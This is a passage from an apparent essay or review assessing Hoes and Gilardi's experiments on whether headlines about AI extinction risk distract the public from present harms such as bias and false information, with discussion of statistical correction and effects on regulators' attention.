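One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and that many tests would produce three or four apparently significant results even if no headline had any effect. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In the larger third experiment, the difference was small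 and in the opposite direction. The result was therefore probably a fluke, though a small effect of this kind remains possible.

In the experiments, reading a few alarming headlines did not make people stop caring about bias or false information. The experiments measured opinions immediately afterwards, so they cannot show what months of such headlines would do. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have limited staff. A regulator with ten inspectors, for example, cannot send all of them to examine both hospital software and the most advanced models.

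Critics of doom talk often worry about those choices. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can draw attention away from documented harms. The review accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple version of the distraction claim, but says they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Finding out would mean tracking budgets and parliamentary hearings over several years to see whether work on present harms shrank as interest in extinction risk grew, or whether public alarm about AI brought more money for both.
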